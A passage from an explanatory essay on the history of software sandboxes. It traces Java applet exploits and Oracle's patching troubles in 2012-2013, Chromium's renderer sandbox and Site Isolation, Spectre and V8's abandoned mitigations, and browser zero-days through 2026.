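Type confusion, in which the runtime treats an object of one type as another, was already known from the 1996 attacks. In two of the later exploits, the attacker's code reached a system class's private variables through an imitation class that declared similar variables public.

Serialization led to similar results. It converts an object into a string of bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds the object later. Programmers who wrote library classes tended to assume that every object had been created by the class's own initialisation code, with its checks, but deserialization can rebuild an object without running that code. For one exploit, the attacker prepared a system object on an unrestricted machine, where its private variables were easy to change, and replaced some bytecode stored inside it. The applet carried only the serialized bytes.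 Rebuilding the object required no special permission, and the library later turned the planted bytecode into a class that could reach restricted packages.

### Stacks without a stranger

Three exploits defeated stack inspection even when it ran in full. The attacker had a trusted class evaluate the attacker's script on a thread where every frame belonged to the library. Each frame had the required permission, so the access controller granted the script's request. Eauvidoum and disk noise credit a researcher named Koivu with the first public demonstration of this technique, called a trusted method chain, in 2010.

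This is close to the gap that Fournet and Gordon identified. Java's rule that a new thread inherits its creator's security context was meant to prevent something similar but evidently did not cover every case. Holzinger and colleagues suggested placing the class that starts a thread at the bottom of the new thread's stack, but they had not tested whether this would break legitimate programs.

### Privileges that programmers didn't know they had

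Library code could give its privileges to a caller explicitly, by calling doPrivileged, or implicitly, by calling a caller-sensitive method that skipped its permission check. More than 20 of the 61 exploits abused implicit elevation. Four abused a system class that explicitly elevated its privileges and then ran whatever the attacker supplied. These four worked only on IBM's version of Java.

This result is surprising because doPrivileged looks like the more dangerous of the two. A mistake inside a privileged block can give an attacker every permission, whereas a deputy without one only helps an attacker with methods that check a single caller. *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, a follow-up study by Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, offers an explanation. Programmers who type doPrivileged know that the next few lines need care, and reviewers can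 search for the word. But calling a caller-sensitive method gives code the extra authority without an explicit request. The method's documentation rarely mentioned this, and nothing in the calling code recorded it for later maintainers.

Even refactoring could create a vulnerability. Programmers often wrap an existing method in a new one, which is usually harmless. But some methods in Java's library checked only their immediate caller, so a wrapper in the library would pass the check for any code that called it. One comment in the library began "Don't refactor". Elsewhere, a security method in Java 7 fetched the class four places up the stack and compared its class loader with another. This worked only if exactly the expected methods were in between.

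In the follow-up, the researchers tried to remove implicit elevation from the Java 8 library. They found 86 methods that examined their callers, 35 of which could skip a permission check as a result. They changed 32 of the 35 so that the check always ran, and deleted one that nothing used. They could not change the other two because the permission check itself called them, so making them run the check would have caused infinite recursion. To keep existing programs working, they then had to wrap 1,399 calls inside the library in doPrivileged, nearly all of them automatically.

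Programmers had introduced the exemptions partly for speed, but the altered library ran a standard set of benchmark programs with no measurable slowdown. It also blocked four known exploits that reached the exempted methods through reflection. The conversion did not repair deputies that called those methods directly, because it gave them a privileged block, as it did every other direct caller, but it did make them possible for a reviewer to find.

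Explicit elevation may have been rarer, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. A later count found more than 1,200 library methods that elevated their privileges explicitly, the same order of magnitude as those 1,399 calls. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different versions and count different things. Holzinger and colleagues asked for more thorough studies before anybody relied on the result.

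### Why the patches did not converge

A program with a fixed number of bugs gets safer as its maintainers remove them. Java's library did not behave like that.

One reason is that attackers built exploits from interchangeable parts. The 61 exploits used only 33 combinations of steps, because several exploits carried out the same combination using different flaws. If Oracle, which had acquired Sun in 2010, closed one way of loading a forbidden class, an attacker could substitute another and keep the rest of the exploit. Even a flaw that achieved little by itself could supply a missing part. Apple told Security Explorations that it considered one such flaw in its QuickTime software a "security hardening" issue, not a vulnerability, because it needed a second flaw to do harm. Security Explorations had a second flaw, in Oracle's library, and used the two together to escape the sandbox.

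Apple's flaw was left over from earlier repairs, in which the company had fixed two bugs separately without considering that an attacker might combine them. Other vendors' repairs also fell short. IBM confirmed in May 2013 that its patches for four of the flaws Security Explorations had reported the previous September were incomplete. According to the follow-up study by Holzinger and colleagues, Security Explorations had needed only slight changes to get three exploits running again. An exploit written for update 25 of Java 7 still worked, with minor modification, on update 74 of Java 8. The log in Security Explorations' *Java SE* shows that Oracle patched a flaw in October 2013 and had to patch it again in March 2016, and this was apparently the flaw the exploit used.

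The list of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7, not counting their subpackages, to eight in update 11 and 47 in update 92 of Java 8. For a given library, a longer list gave more protection, but anything dangerous that nobody had thought to add remained available. Holzinger and colleagues regarded the growth as a dangerous trend, because even a few such packages had been hard to keep out of applets' reach.

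"An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation" estimated that changing a handful of caller-sensitive methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits it examined. But making the change abruptly would have broken existing programs, which Oracle was reluctant to do. Of the 61 exploits, 28 needed only a single step, and the flaws they used were too varied for any single redesign to fix.

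New Java features kept introducing the same kinds of flaws. Adam Gowdiak, the founder of Security Explorations, had been breaking Java's security since 2002, and in 2005 his team reported more than 20 flaws to Sun, along with techniques for exploiting them. Sun responded with a library class that made reflection safer. When Security Explorations returned to Java in 2012, the same techniques worked on newly written code in Java 7. By November of that year, the company had found a total of 50 flaws in Oracle's, Apple's and IBM's versions of Java, most of them connected with reflection.

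### The arithmetic of scale

In 1996 the Java library had few enough sensitive operations for one team to review them all. *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley's proposal that eventually disabled the Security Manager, reports that the library came to have more than 1,000 methods that had to check for permission, including the one that opens a file for writing. More than 1,200 methods had to elevate their privileges. The method that gets the local time had to do so because it reads a time-zone file that the calling program may have no right to read. The maintainers had to review every change to any of these methods.

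Suppose, for illustration, that there are about 2,200 sites and that programmers get each one right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong sites is 2,200 × 0.001, or 2.2. The chance that none is wrong is 0.999 raised to the power of 2,200, which is about 11%. For a 90% chance of a library with no mistakes, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 21,000 sites.

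This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the error rate and the mistakes were certainly not independent. The first seven flaws on Security Explorations' list were one mistake repeated in seven neighbouring classes that dealt with statistics. If the average number of mistakes stays the same, such clustering makes a flawless release more likely, but a flawed one will have more holes. Many mistakes would also be harmless alone, and Security Explorations classed most of its 50 flaws as partial bypasses. On the other hand, the 2,200 figure excludes every method that needed a check and had none, as well as the bytecode verifier and the rest of the runtime.

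The calculation also describes the library at a single moment, but the library kept changing. Each release added sites, and each change to an old site was another chance for error. An attacker could choose among all the sites.

### The crisis of 2012 and 2013

On 2 April 2012, Security Explorations sent Oracle reports of 19 flaws, and it reported 11 more before the end of the month. The company said in its first press statement that it had written 12 exploits that escaped the sandbox completely. Oracle fixed three of the flaws in June and planned to deal with the rest in October and the following February, in keeping with its four-month update schedule.

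In late August, researchers discovered an attack on Java 7 that was already in use, and Security Explorations' *information regarding recently discovered Java 7 attack* (2012) matched its components to flaws in the April reports. On 23 August, Oracle had told the company that 19 of the 25 outstanding flaws, including two of those in the attack, were fixed in its internal code and awaiting a future release. The attack did not work on Java 6, where the affected code still used the safer class that Sun had written after 2005. Java 7 had replaced it with new code that lacked the protection. Java 7 had also changed a SunToolkit method from private to public. The method returned other classes' private variables with their protection switched off.

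On 30 August, Oracle released an emergency update that removed two methods from one class. This disabled every full bypass that Gowdiak's company had written, but many of the underlying flaws remained. The next day Gowdiak (2012) reported a new flaw to Oracle, the wrapper method in the method-handle code, which made some of those bypasses usable again. His company later found that this flaw alone allowed a complete escape.

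The same thing happened after one update to Java 7 after another:

| Oracle's update | Released | Complete bypass reported to Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Update 7 | 30 August 2012 | 31 August |
| Update 9 | 16 October 2012 | 25 September, before the update |
| Update 11 | 13 January 2013 | 18 January |
| Update 15 | 19 February 2013 | 25 February |
| Update 17 | 4 March 2013 | 4 March |
| Update 21 | 16 April 2013 | 22 April |

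All of these reports came from one company with ten years of practice. It insisted that Java was not easy to break, since a reliable escape usually took more than one flaw and deep knowledge of the runtime. That is a partial defence of the design, but it was less reassuring for users, because criminals could use a published exploit without that knowledge.

Oracle and Security Explorations disagreed about how quickly Oracle could have fixed the flaw reported in September 2012, which affected every version since Java 1.4. Oracle said the report had arrived too late for the October update, which was already in final testing. Delaying that update would also have held up 139 fixes for programs that included Java. Security Explorations then wrote its own repair in under half an hour. It changed 25 characters and, in the company's view, needed no testing with other programs. Oracle still waited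 until February to release a fix. It is hard to say whether such a small repair could safely have gone out untested, since many short repairs to this library had turned out to be incomplete, and the flaw was itself in code that Oracle had recently corrected.

In January 2013 the problem reached the general public. US-CERT's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, warned on 10 January that a flaw let applets grant themselves permission to run any code. Attackers were exploiting the flaw, and exploit code was publicly available. They could attack users who simply visited a malicious page or a legitimate one that an attacker had altered. US-CERT had issued an alert with the same title the previous August. Engadget's *US-CERT warns users to disable Java in web browsers* (2013) reported that Apple and Mozilla, the maker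 of Firefox, were moving to block Java in their browsers without waiting for a fix.

Oracle issued update 11 on 13 January and rated both flaws it fixed 10 out of 10 for severity. A day later, US-CERT's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013) still recommended temporarily disabling Java in web browsers, citing the number and severity of these and earlier flaws. In a longer alert, the agency predicted that researchers or attackers would probably find more. On 18 January, Security Explorations' *Java 7 Update 11 confirmed to be vulnerable* (2013) reported two new flaws. Gowdiak's team had looked for more after noticing that Oracle had fixed only part of the exploited weakness.

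Update 11 also changed the default security setting so that Java always prompted the user before running an unsigned applet, an arrangement known as click-to-play. Previously, an unsigned applet could start as soon as the page loaded. The prompt was in effect a second boundary in front of the sandbox, and it depended on both the user's judgment and more of Oracle's code. On 27 January, Security Explorations reported a way to bypass the security settings that controlled the prompt, which Oracle fixed on 1 February.

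By 2013 Oracle and its critics sometimes disagreed about what counted as a vulnerability. Security Explorations' *New security issues affecting Oracle's Java SE 7u15* (2013) announced two flaws that together gave a complete sandbox bypass. Oracle accepted one and called the other "allowed behavior". Security Explorations replied with similar cases in which Java did refuse access, and the two sides argued until June, when Oracle closed the report as not a vulnerability. Oracle also decided that one of the flaws reported in March was not a vulnerability, saying that Java's specification did not forbid what the code did. Dean and colleagues had complained in 1996 that nobody had written down a precise security policy to compare Java with, and seventeen years later the lack of one still made it possible to dispute whether a step in a working escape was a bug.

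The flaws are easier to count than the attacks that used them. The follow-up study by Holzinger and colleagues quotes annual security reports in which Cisco, the network equipment maker, attributed 87% of web exploits to Java in 2013 and 91% in 2014. These figures cover only the attacks Cisco observed, but they put Java far ahead of Flash and Adobe's PDF software. Published updates protected only those who installed them, and Gowdiak later found that Oracle's own Java Cloud Service lacked about 150 security fixes the company had made since around the end of 2012.

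Security Explorations' *Yet another Reflection API flaw affecting Oracle's Java SE* (2013), published on 22 April, six days after update 21, reported a flaw that again allowed a complete escape from the sandbox. This time, an attack through a browser also required the user to accept a warning about running a potentially malicious program. According to Eauvidoum and disk noise, from 2014 the makers of Chrome and Firefox began to disable by default the plug-in interface that Java needed, so most web pages could no longer start an applet.

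## 2008 to 2019: browsers move the boundary to the operating-system process

Browsers that dropped Java applets still ran strangers' programs, because most web pages contain JavaScript, which browsers execute themselves. JavaScript runtimes also had security bugs, as did the browser code that decoded images and laid out text. Google designed Chrome, first released in September 2008, assuming such bugs would always exist. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), a post from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, described perfect code as almost impossible in a program so large and complex.

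In 2008, most browsers ran as a single process, so a bug in any part could give an attacker all of the user's permissions. That year, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis considered an attacker who owned a web domain, could attract visitors, and knew of an unpatched bug that let a page run any machine code inside the browser. The domain and its certificate cost about $5, and in an earlier study the researchers had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. They wanted to stop this attacker from installing persistent malware, recording what the user typed in other programs, or reading the user's files.

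Sun had tried to keep applets from taking over the Java runtime. Chromium's designers instead assumed that an attacker could take over the page-rendering code, and they tried to limit what the attacker could do from there.

### Two kinds of process

Chromium runs one privileged browser process and several renderer processes. A renderer turns a web page into a picture by parsing the page, running its JavaScript and decoding its images, the jobs that had caused most browser vulnerabilities. The browser process manages windows, cookies, saved passwords and the network connection. In 2008 the renderer had about 1,000,000 lines of code and the browser process about 700,000.

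The designers kept risky work out of the browser process even when this was awkward. To show a website's icon in a tab, for example, the browser process downloads the image file and sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels. A malicious icon can therefore exploit a bug in the image decoder only inside a renderer.

Each operating system has its own way to restrict a renderer. On Windows, every process carries a security token that records its user and that user's groups and privileges. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the token with the file's list of permitted users. Chromium gives renderers a token in which almost every identity is marked "deny only", which means Windows can use that identity to refuse a request but not to grant one. According to Chromium's current design document, *Sandbox*, it is nearly impossible to find an existing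 resource that Windows will open for a process with such a token. Other Windows settings stop renderers from starting new processes, using the clipboard or sending messages to other programs' windows.

On Linux, Chromium uses namespaces to hide the user's files and then installs a seccomp filter, a short program that the kernel runs at each system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, and it can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. It can't read a file name stored in the process's memory, so it can't restrict access to certain paths. On macOS, Chromium gives the kernel a profile, a set of rules that forbids anything not explicitly allowed. A renderer can't remove the filter or the profile once it is in place.

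### How a renderer gets anything done

The renderer has too few permissions to fetch a page or display it, so it has to send requests to the browser process, which checks each one and carries out those it accepts.

To load a web page or image, the renderer asks the browser process to fetch it. The browser process fetches ordinary web addresses, but for most renderers it refuses addresses beginning with "file:", which refer to the user's disk. The renderer draws the page in memory, and the browser process copies the picture to the window. The browser process also receives the user's keystrokes and forwards them to the renderer only while the user is typing into the page.

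File uploads were harder, because webmail users need to attach documents. When Ana clicks an upload button, the browser process displays the list of files, and choosing one gives permission to upload it. The browser process records that this renderer may have the file, and the permission lasts until the renderer exits. This comes close to the capabilities that Hardy recommended, because Ana names the file and grants access to it in a single act. It also shows how a system can determine what a request means without trusting the program that makes it.

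### One compromise, step by step

Suppose that Ana visits a malicious page while her passwords are in keys.txt.

1. The page contains a malformed image, which the browser process downloads and passes to a renderer.
2. The renderer's image decoder trusts a size stated in the file and writes past the end of the memory set aside for the picture. The attacker has arranged the image so that the processor ends up running the attacker's instructions. Everything in the renderer is now under the attacker's control, including the JavaScript runtime and all its checks.
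3. The attacker's code tries to open keys.txt. Chromium has altered some Windows library functions inside the renderer so that they forward requests to the browser process, but the attacker's code can skip them and make the system call directly.
4. The Windows kernel compares the renderer's token with the permissions on keys.txt, finds nothing that allows access and returns an error.
5. The code then asks the browser process to fetch the "file:" address of keys.txt. The browser process refuses. It also refuses to upload the file, because Ana hasn't chosen it.

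The altered library functions in step 3 share memory with the hostile code, as Java's Security Manager did, but Chromium uses them only to keep older code working and doesn't rely on them for security. An applet could open keys.txt once it had removed the Security Manager, whereas an attacker in a renderer still needs a second bug, in the kernel or the browser process. Attackers have since found such bugs repeatedly.

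Shortly before Chrome's release, Barth and colleagues found a bug that tested the design. The renderer's XML library would fetch any address that a document specified for inclusion, and the renderer passed these requests on unchecked. Their trial attack could retrieve pages from other websites, but the browser process blocked its request for a local file, using a check that nobody had designed with this bug in mind.

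Barth and colleagues also sorted the 129 vulnerabilities that Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple had patched in their browsers over the previous year. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 were in parts that Chromium puts in the renderer and 11 were in parts it puts in the browser process. Eight of those 11 came from passing badly checked input to system calls. Further sandboxing would not have helped much with those eight, since the browser has to make such calls at some point. Barth and colleagues cautioned that vulnerability counts are an imperfect measure, and the vendors counted their bugs differently.

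Chrome's sandbox still had some gaps. USB drives often used a file system without permission lists, so a compromised renderer could read and write files on them. Plug-ins ran in their own processes but, by default, outside the sandbox and with all of the user's permissions, because existing plug-ins expected those permissions. Chrome's sandbox therefore gave no protection against an applet that escaped Java's sandbox.

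The Chromium project also acknowledges that on Windows there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from making system calls, so a kernel bug can undo all the other restrictions. It has since blocked renderers from calling the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and graphics, which leaves less kernel code exposed to attack.

### Websites that shared a renderer

The first design protected Ana's computer from the web but didn't protect websites from one another. A browser's same-origin policy prevents a script from one website from reading another site's pages or data. In 2008 Chromium relied on the renderer alone to enforce this, and the browser process treated a renderer as acting for the whole web. Barth and colleagues wrote that an attacker who took over a renderer could get every site's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, and all the passwords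 saved in the browser. The attacker in the example couldn't open keys.txt but might well get into Ana's bank account.

Giving each site its own process was difficult for Chromium because web pages often contain frames, which display other pages inside them, and a frame holding an advertisement or a payment form usually comes from a different site. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* records that such frames usually shared a process with the surrounding page. The browser also tended to stay in the same process when a user followed a link to another site, and it reused processes when too many were running.

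Researchers had already built browsers with stricter separation, but these broke existing websites. SubOS separated pages by their full addresses. Tahoma ran sites in virtual machines, but each site had to publish a list of its addresses and the user had to approve it. Barth and colleagues decided that a browser was only as useful as the sites it could display, so they left separating websites from one another out of their design's scope.

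This became harder to defend as people kept more of their personal data in online accounts. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, observed that attacks on data from other sites were becoming more common as easier targets such as Java applets and Flash disappeared. Chromium's overview of its defences, also titled *Site Isolation*, lists between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each of five successive versions of Chrome, 56 in all, with no downward trend. By 2019 the browser had more than five million lines of C++ (Reis, 2019, *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*).

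Google's engineers had been working on separating sites for several years when a discovery about processors made it urgent.

### Spectre: reading memory without a bug in the program

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a class of attacks called Spectre. It exploits the way fast processors avoid waiting.

Fetching a value from main memory is slow for a processor. If the next step depends on that value, the processor guesses what will happen and continues, which is called speculative execution. This saves time when the guess is right, and when it is wrong the processor discards the results and goes back. *Spectre Attacks*, a 2018 paper by Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, points out that processor designers had assumed wrong guesses didn't matter for security because the processor always discarded their results.

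But the clean-up left behind any data the processor had loaded into its cache during a wrong guess. The cache is a small, very fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program can't inspect it directly, but it can time a read, and cached data arrives sooner.

Suppose a script on a malicious page has a list of ten numbers and asks for number 5,000. The JavaScript runtime has inserted a check that compares the position with the list's length, so the request should fail. Röttger and Janc (2021), writing for Google's security blog, use a length check of this kind as their example. The attack goes roughly like this:

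- The script first makes many valid requests, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
- When the script asks for number 5,000, the processor guesses that this check will pass too. It reads whatever is stored at that place in memory, which might be the letter K in a password belonging to another site. Computers store K as the number 75.
- Still guessing, the processor uses that number to pick an item from a second list, and so loads item 75 into the cache.
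- The check finishes and fails. The processor discards both values, and the script receives only the response that the language prescribes for a bad request.
- The script times how long it takes to read each item in the second list. Item 75 is faster than the rest, so the secret letter was K.

The JavaScript runtime worked correctly, and its check was in the right place and gave the right answer. Type safety concerns the values a program can obtain, but the script worked out the letter from a delay without ever obtaining it as a value. In January 2018, *spectre and the end of langsec*, a post on the programming blog wingolog, called Spectre the most devastating vulnerability yet found in the language-based approach to security.

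### Why the JavaScript team gave up on repairs

Google's V8 team, which builds Chrome's JavaScript runtime, spent much of 2018 trying to fix Spectre in software. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes how this failed.

They first attacked their own product and concluded that in most languages that give programs a clock, an attacker can write a "universal read gadget", a procedure that obeys all the language's rules and can read any memory in its own process. The gadget can only read, so Spectre doesn't let a script change data or open a file. Their JavaScript version read more than 10 bytes per second using a coarse clock, enough to read a twenty-character password in about two seconds once it has been located. A C++ version with a precise clock read over 1,000 bytes per second with 99.99% accuracy.

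Browser makers' quickest response was to make clocks less precise. Data in the fastest cache might arrive 3 nanoseconds sooner than data in the next one, while a typical clock available to programs ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds. But a script can repeat the measurement until the differences add up to something the clock can detect. This takes about *r*/*d* repetitions, where *r* is the clock's resolution and *d* is the difference produced by one repetition. Here that is 1,000/3, or roughly 334. A coarser clock therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that repetition can expose nearly any optimisation, because an optimisation is worth having only if it keeps saving time for as long as the program runs, so an attacker can always trigger it often enough to notice the savings.

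The team also changed the machine code that V8 generates, and measured the cost on a set of JavaScript test programs called Octane.

| Change to the generated code | Effect on the processor | Cost on Octane |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch | Waits for each check to finish | 2.8 times slower |
| Retpolines, a replacement for indirect jumps | Stops guessing where those jumps lead | 1.52 times slower |
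| Masking of list positions | Replaces a bad position with zero, even during a wrong guess | 10% slower |
| Masking of all reads that depend on a check | Extends the same protection to other kinds of check | 19% slower |

Mcilroy and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model of a processor, that the last method blocks attacks that rely on the processor wrongly guessing the result of a check. It doesn't block other variants of Spectre. In the variant they found hardest, the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, so it briefly works with an old value. Code then has to be safe even if its own writes haven't happened yet, and the team wrote that this variant "defeats everything we could think of".

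The repairs were also hard to maintain. They did not change a program's results, so they looked like wasted work, and one engineer added an optimisation to V8 that unintentionally removed some of them. Full protection would have required similar changes to millions of lines of C++ elsewhere in the browser. In May 2018, Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* reported that the V8 engineers were increasingly convinced there was "no viable alternative" to putting websites in separate processes.

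This failure differed from Java's. Oracle could in principle have found every faulty method in its library, but even a flawless library would have run on processors that execute instructions speculatively. The failure of language-level protection here is limited to secrets held in the same address space as the untrusted code. A runtime can still stop one script from altering another's data, and keeping secrets out of a process means that process cannot leak them.

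Some companies still accept the risk of running different customers' code in one process. Cloudflare, which runs customers' JavaScript on its servers, explains in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of customers can share a process, which makes programs start faster and uses resources more efficiently. The company adds other defences, and can move certain scripts to their own process, but it admits that Spectre attacks within a process are very hard to mitigate.

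### One site per process

Site Isolation, the architecture that Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov describe, gives each website its own renderer processes and is meant to stop two kinds of attacker. A renderer exploit attacker has used a bug to take complete control of the renderer. He can read its memory and send false messages to the browser process, for instance claiming to be Ana's bank and asking for its cookies. A memory disclosure attacker, such as one using Spectre, can read everything in the renderer's memory but can't run forbidden code or forge messages. The second attacker is weaker but harder to get rid of, because he doesn't depend on a bug that the browser's makers could fix.

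The kernel has no concept of a website, so it couldn't enforce the same-origin policy. Reis and colleagues argue that a program running code from several untrusted sources must put each source in its own process. The kernel can then keep the sources apart without identifying them. This partly resolves the trade-off between high and low boundaries, but Chromium's browser process still has to assign every page to the right renderer.

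**Frames in other processes.** Separating frames from the pages around them took the most work. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the advertisement now runs in its own renderer, and the news page's renderer holds only a placeholder for it. Web standards allow the page to send the advertisement a message, which the browser process passes to the other renderer. Each renderer draws its own frames, and a separate process combines the images, so neither site can read what the other has drawn. Many features were designed for pages that ran entirely in one process. To search a page for a word, for example, the browser process now has to query several renderers and combine the results without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another's frame.

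Separate processes are not enough if a malicious page can request another site's data. Web pages may include images and scripts from anywhere, so an attacker's page could request a user's bank statement as though it were an image. The statement wouldn't display, but it would be in the memory of the attacker's renderer. Chromium therefore inspects responses before they reach a renderer and withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON, the formats that usually carry private data. Many sites mislabel their scripts as HTML, so Chromium checks that the beginning of a file matches its label before blocking it. With this check it blocks fewer than 1% of responses, while going by labels alone would block 20% and break many pages.

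The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to. If a renderer for an attacker's site requests a bank's cookies or saved passwords, the browser process blocks the request and can shut the renderer down, since an uncompromised renderer would never make it. These checks matter only against an attacker who has compromised a renderer. Chrome 67 introduced Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers in 2018 as a defence against Spectre, but protection against fully compromised renderers came only with Chrome 77 in 2019.

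### What it cost and what it bought

The project took five years, and about 350 people added or changed approximately 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. The process boundary is appealing because it is simple, but adopting it took a lot of code, and most of the work went into making existing web pages behave as before.

Google measured the effect on users by comparing two equal groups running Chrome 69 on Windows in October 2018. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9 to 13%, because each renderer did less work. The time until a page first showed any content increased by at most 2.25%, partly because Chrome kept a spare renderer ready for the next site. Going back or forward to a page that the browser had already stored slowed down more, with the faster loads taking 28% longer, up from 177 to 227 milliseconds. Memory use could also rise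 much more for single pages. One gaming site with frames from many other sites needed ten renderers and 89% more memory when the researchers opened it by itself.

The V8 team's repairs slowed JavaScript more than Site Isolation did and protected less. Once Site Isolation was in place, Chrome removed those repairs and restored the precise clocks it had taken away from web developers.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages, a type of bug they believe Site Isolation blocks by design. Chrome received two reports of such bugs in the six months after Site Isolation's release, compared with nine in the six months before, and Site Isolation stopped both from working. These are small numbers from the system's own developers, who also expected researchers to shift to other kinds of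 bugs.

They were open about what the system leaves exposed:

- Pages from the same site can share a process, even if different people control them. Chromium treats mail.example.com and blog.example.com as one site, because up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that lets such pages combine. An attack called Spook.js later took advantage of this. According to Kaspersky's *Spook.js, a scary bedtime story*, its developers used it to steal a user's password on Tumblr, a site that hosts many people's blogs.
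- Images, video and scripts from other sites still enter a page's renderer, as does private data that the filter can't identify.
- Some attacks related to Spectre can read memory across the boundary between processes, or from the kernel. Site Isolation depends on operating-system and processor makers to stop these.

The last of these means that process-level isolation doesn't fully solve Spectre either. But it leaves the remaining problem to processor and kernel makers, who can address it because they know where the boundaries between processes are and can clear or separate hardware state when execution crosses them. They couldn't do the same within a single process, because they can't tell which parts of it belong to which website.

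Phones have less memory, so protection there is weaker. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that Chrome on Android isolates only the sites most likely to hold personal information, such as those where the user has entered a password, and isolates none on devices with less than 2 GB of memory. Chrome on iPhones uses Apple's browser engine, which doesn't support Site Isolation.

Other browsers had also moved web pages into restricted processes by 2019, but pages from different sites could still share a process. Mozilla rebuilt Firefox to put different sites in separate processes, in a project called Fission, and brought the change to desktop users in late 2021.

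## 2019 to 2026: how well the browser boundary has held

Attackers have broken out of Chrome's renderers several times since 2019, even with Site Isolation in place. It is still fair to say that the boundary has largely held, mainly because a complete attack usually requires chaining two or more flaws. However, the published figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first seem.

### Exploited flaws, 2024 to 2026

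Researchers usually measure browser security by counting zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 across all products in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Browsers accounted for at most eight of the 2025 zero-days (less than 10%), and operating systems accounted for 39. Browser attacks were much more common in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers take the fall since then as a sign that browser defences are working. They also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if browsers were no safer.

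Techzine (2026) reports eight exploited zero-days in Chrome alone in 2025. Chrome had reached eight again by 10 November 2026, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026).

At least four of the eight flaws from 2026 were in code that handles web pages, which is mostly the renderer's job. The first was in the code for CSS, the language that describes a page's appearance, and OODA Loop's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) said an attacker would need another vulnerability to leave the sandbox. Two were in V8, the JavaScript runtime. One of these let an attacker run code inside the sandbox, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Releases Emergency Update to Patch Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2026). The other was a type confusion, according to Underhill's *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth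 Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026). The same kind of failure undid Java's applet sandbox in 1996. The November flaw was in the code for XML. A fifth flaw was in Dawn, a graphics layer, and SecurityWeek (2026) noted that attackers often use such flaws to escape the sandbox. Google discloses little while users are still updating, so outsiders can't sort all eight into renderer bugs and escapes.

The escapes of 2025 are better documented. Charrier and colleagues describe five and conclude that none was generic to the browser sandbox, because each exploited something specific to an operating system or a graphics chip. That seems a little generous to Chrome, since one of the five exploited a flaw in Chrome's own messaging between processes on Windows. The messaging code failed to check a special value standing for a handle, which is a process's reference to something the kernel manages. A compromised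 renderer could use the mistake to obtain handles that gave it control over more privileged processes.

### An escape through a graphics driver

Another of the five, CVE-2025-6558, shows how far an exploit chain may have to go. Web pages can draw 3D graphics, but a renderer has no direct access to the graphics chip. Chrome checks the page's drawing commands in a layer called ANGLE, then passes them to a library written by the chip's maker.

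On devices with Mali graphics chips, that library wrote past the end of a memory buffer if a program replaced the buffer's contents while an earlier operation was still using it. Each command was valid alone, and Chrome's developers had assumed that a series of valid commands was safe to pass on.

Charrier and colleagues saw attackers combine this graphics flaw with two others. The attackers used the first flaw to take control of the renderer, the graphics flaw to escape it, and then a flaw in the Linux kernel's timers. Google fixed the graphics flaw by making ANGLE reject that order of commands, so the fix did not depend on phone makers replacing the faulty library.

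The browser process can also become a confused deputy. In early 2026, Google found a flaw that let a compromised renderer get the browser process to read local files, the same request that failed in the example of Ana's keys.txt. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years.

### The arithmetic of two boundaries

Suppose an attacker who wants Ana's files has a renderer flaw 30% of the time and a sandbox escape 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the attacker has both 3% of the time (0.30 × 0.10). Without a sandbox around the renderer, the attacker would need only the renderer flaw, and would have it 30% of the time.

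Independence is a strong assumption. The general rule is

P(both) = P(renderer flaw) × P(escape, given a renderer flaw).

If the attacker has an escape only when a renderer flaw is also available, the second factor rises from 10% to a third, and the attacker has both 10% of the time. Spyware companies make this overlap more likely because they can collect both kinds of flaw and keep them until they have a pair that works together. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to such companies in 2025 than to traditional state espionage groups. Delayed updates also make the overlap more likely, since a user who hasn't restarted the browser for two months is missing the fixes for both kinds of flaw.

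Sometimes one flaw is enough to escape the sandbox, and then the multiplication doesn't apply. In June 2026 Google fixed a flaw in ANGLE that, according to SecurityWeek (2026), could let a malicious page escape, apparently without a separate renderer flaw.

An attacker who can wait also has better odds. If an attacker has a 3% chance of having both flaws in any given month, and the months are independent, the chance of having both at least once in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. A second boundary therefore protects most people from a casual attacker much better than it protects a chosen victim from a determined attacker.

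### A sandbox inside the renderer

Google has since added a third boundary, this one in-process. According to V8's developers, every Chrome exploit caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began by corrupting memory in a renderer, and 60% of those initial flaws were in V8.

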